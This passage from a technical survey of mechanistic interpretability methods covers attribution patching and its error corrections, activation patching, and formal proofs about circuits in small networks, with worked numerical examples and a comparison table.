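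Selecting neurons using frozen multipliers with the halving rule worked better than using integrated gradients in most settings, and it took one backward pass instead of ten. The frozen weights can therefore help find important neurons even though they are not the model's true slopes. The final tests used the original model, so their results don't depend on the frozen version being correct.

Other work applies attribution graphs to new problems. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits a fact in a language model and uses the graphs to locate where the model stores it. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It likewise freezes normalization and attention and uses transcoders with error terms. Each graph is exact only for one prompt at one denoising step.

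### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. The model runs on the first prompt, but with one component's activation a replaced by its value a′ from the second prompt. The component's effect is the resulting change in the model's score. This is exact for that component, pair of prompts and score, but each component needs a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

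Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂(score)/∂a

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. The estimate is a tangent approximation, so it can be far off for a large change. Suppose the score depends on one activation as a · sigmoid(a). Changing a from 2 to −2 lowers the score by 2, but the estimate is a fall of 4.36. Changing a from −2 to 2 raises the score by 2, but the estimate is a fall of 0.36.

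This error is particularly severe for attention weights because the softmax saturates. If one token's score is 6 and the only other token's score is 0, the first token's attention weight is 0.998. Lowering its score to 0 reduces the weight by 0.498, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.015. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the new score and using the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all the attention scores takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

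They also correct a second error, which occurs when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the true effects are 10 and −9.5, the total is 0.5, but overestimating the second by 5%, as −9.975, shrinks the total to 0.025. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. This makes an important component less likely to get an estimated effect near zero, but the average no longer shows whether the component raised or lowered the score.

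Kramár and colleagues use these estimates only to decide which components to patch first. A poor estimate therefore usually adds computation, but it can also make them miss an important component. They patch random groups of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be.

### How well the estimates agree

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the two methods on connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large.

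*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. The overall rankings of estimated and true effects agreed moderately well, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.35 to 0.72.

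They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). They therefore add the second-order term

½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a

and H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives with respect to the activation. Software can compute this term without building the whole matrix. For a large patch, they split the change into several steps and recalculate the derivatives at each one. In the example of changing a from 2 to −2, one correction improves the estimate from −4.36 to −3.96, and using two steps gives −2.08, close to the true −2.

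The table gives some of the results. In the name task, the model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to, and in the fact task it must complete a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
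| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |

The correction works well for names, except on Pythia-410M, where the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots. It helps much less for facts. Integrated gradients along the line from a to a′ and the multi-step correction should both converge to the true effect as the number of steps grows. On the Gemma fact task, the two agree closely but are still about 40% off. This suggests that most of the remaining error there has a cause other than curvature, such as a difference in how the experiment computed the measured and estimated effects.

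A score based on the size of the correction relative to the original estimate helps identify which components need correcting. On GPT-2, correcting only the components selected with this score gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which corrects attribution patching's estimates without second derivatives. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so Guided-AP patches a small sample of components and adds their median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

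With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, 256 measurements cover about 1% of a layer's neurons.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and correct for it. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual statements, but raised it by 52% on a name task with Qwen2.5-7B, so the correction needs checking on each new task.

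Measured effects also depend on the kind of intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares patching a whole internal state with a learned interchange, which swaps only a trained part of that state. Freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of whole-state patching. The learned interchange also had effects outside the route under study, largely through the attention weights. A small attention weight α becomes large only when its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. A learned direction can produce such a rise where whole-state patching does not. Frozen attention may therefore be adequate for whole-state patching but miss much of a learned interchange's effect outside the route under study.

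### Proofs about small transformers and circuits

Frozen linear maps and patching experiments guarantee nothing about untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues use explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for a model. They studied transformers with a single attention layer, no MLP layers and no normalization, trained to output the largest number in a list.

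One proof is to run the model on every possible list, which would take 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. If the explanation is that the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a program can check how much more the head attends to larger numbers and how reliably it copies them, then calculate the worst case for whole groups of lists at once.

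*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to use such proofs to evaluate an explanation as well. A program takes the model's weights and the explanation and calculates a lower bound on accuracy. A more faithful explanation should give a higher bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. The bound is valid even if the explanation is poor, though it may then be too low to be useful.

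The main obstacle is the part of the model's behavior that the explanation leaves out. If 100 small leftover terms can each change a score by up to 0.01, a worst-case proof has to allow for a total change of 1. If their signs were random, the total would typically be no more than about 0.1. Gross and colleagues found that such errors accumulate and weaken the bounds. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behavior, but the estimates would no longer be guarantees.

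Circuits are the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior. Most methods for finding circuits test them on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably stay faithful to the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs.

For example, one circuit in the small ReLU network consists of A and C, with B's output set to 0. If each feature moves by up to 0.2 from (1, 4), all the units stay on, so the full network computes −2x₁ + 5 and the circuit computes −x₁ + x₂ + 1. Both scores are positive throughout this range, so the circuit provably gives the same class, but its score is always 0.6 to 1.4 too high. Whether the circuit counts as faithful therefore depends on whether the guarantee concerns the class or the score.

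The same kind of proof for a large language model would have to cover attention and normalization, and a far larger network than those in the formal explanation experiments. The work on language model circuits described above uses interventions instead, and its results apply to the prompts that researchers tested.
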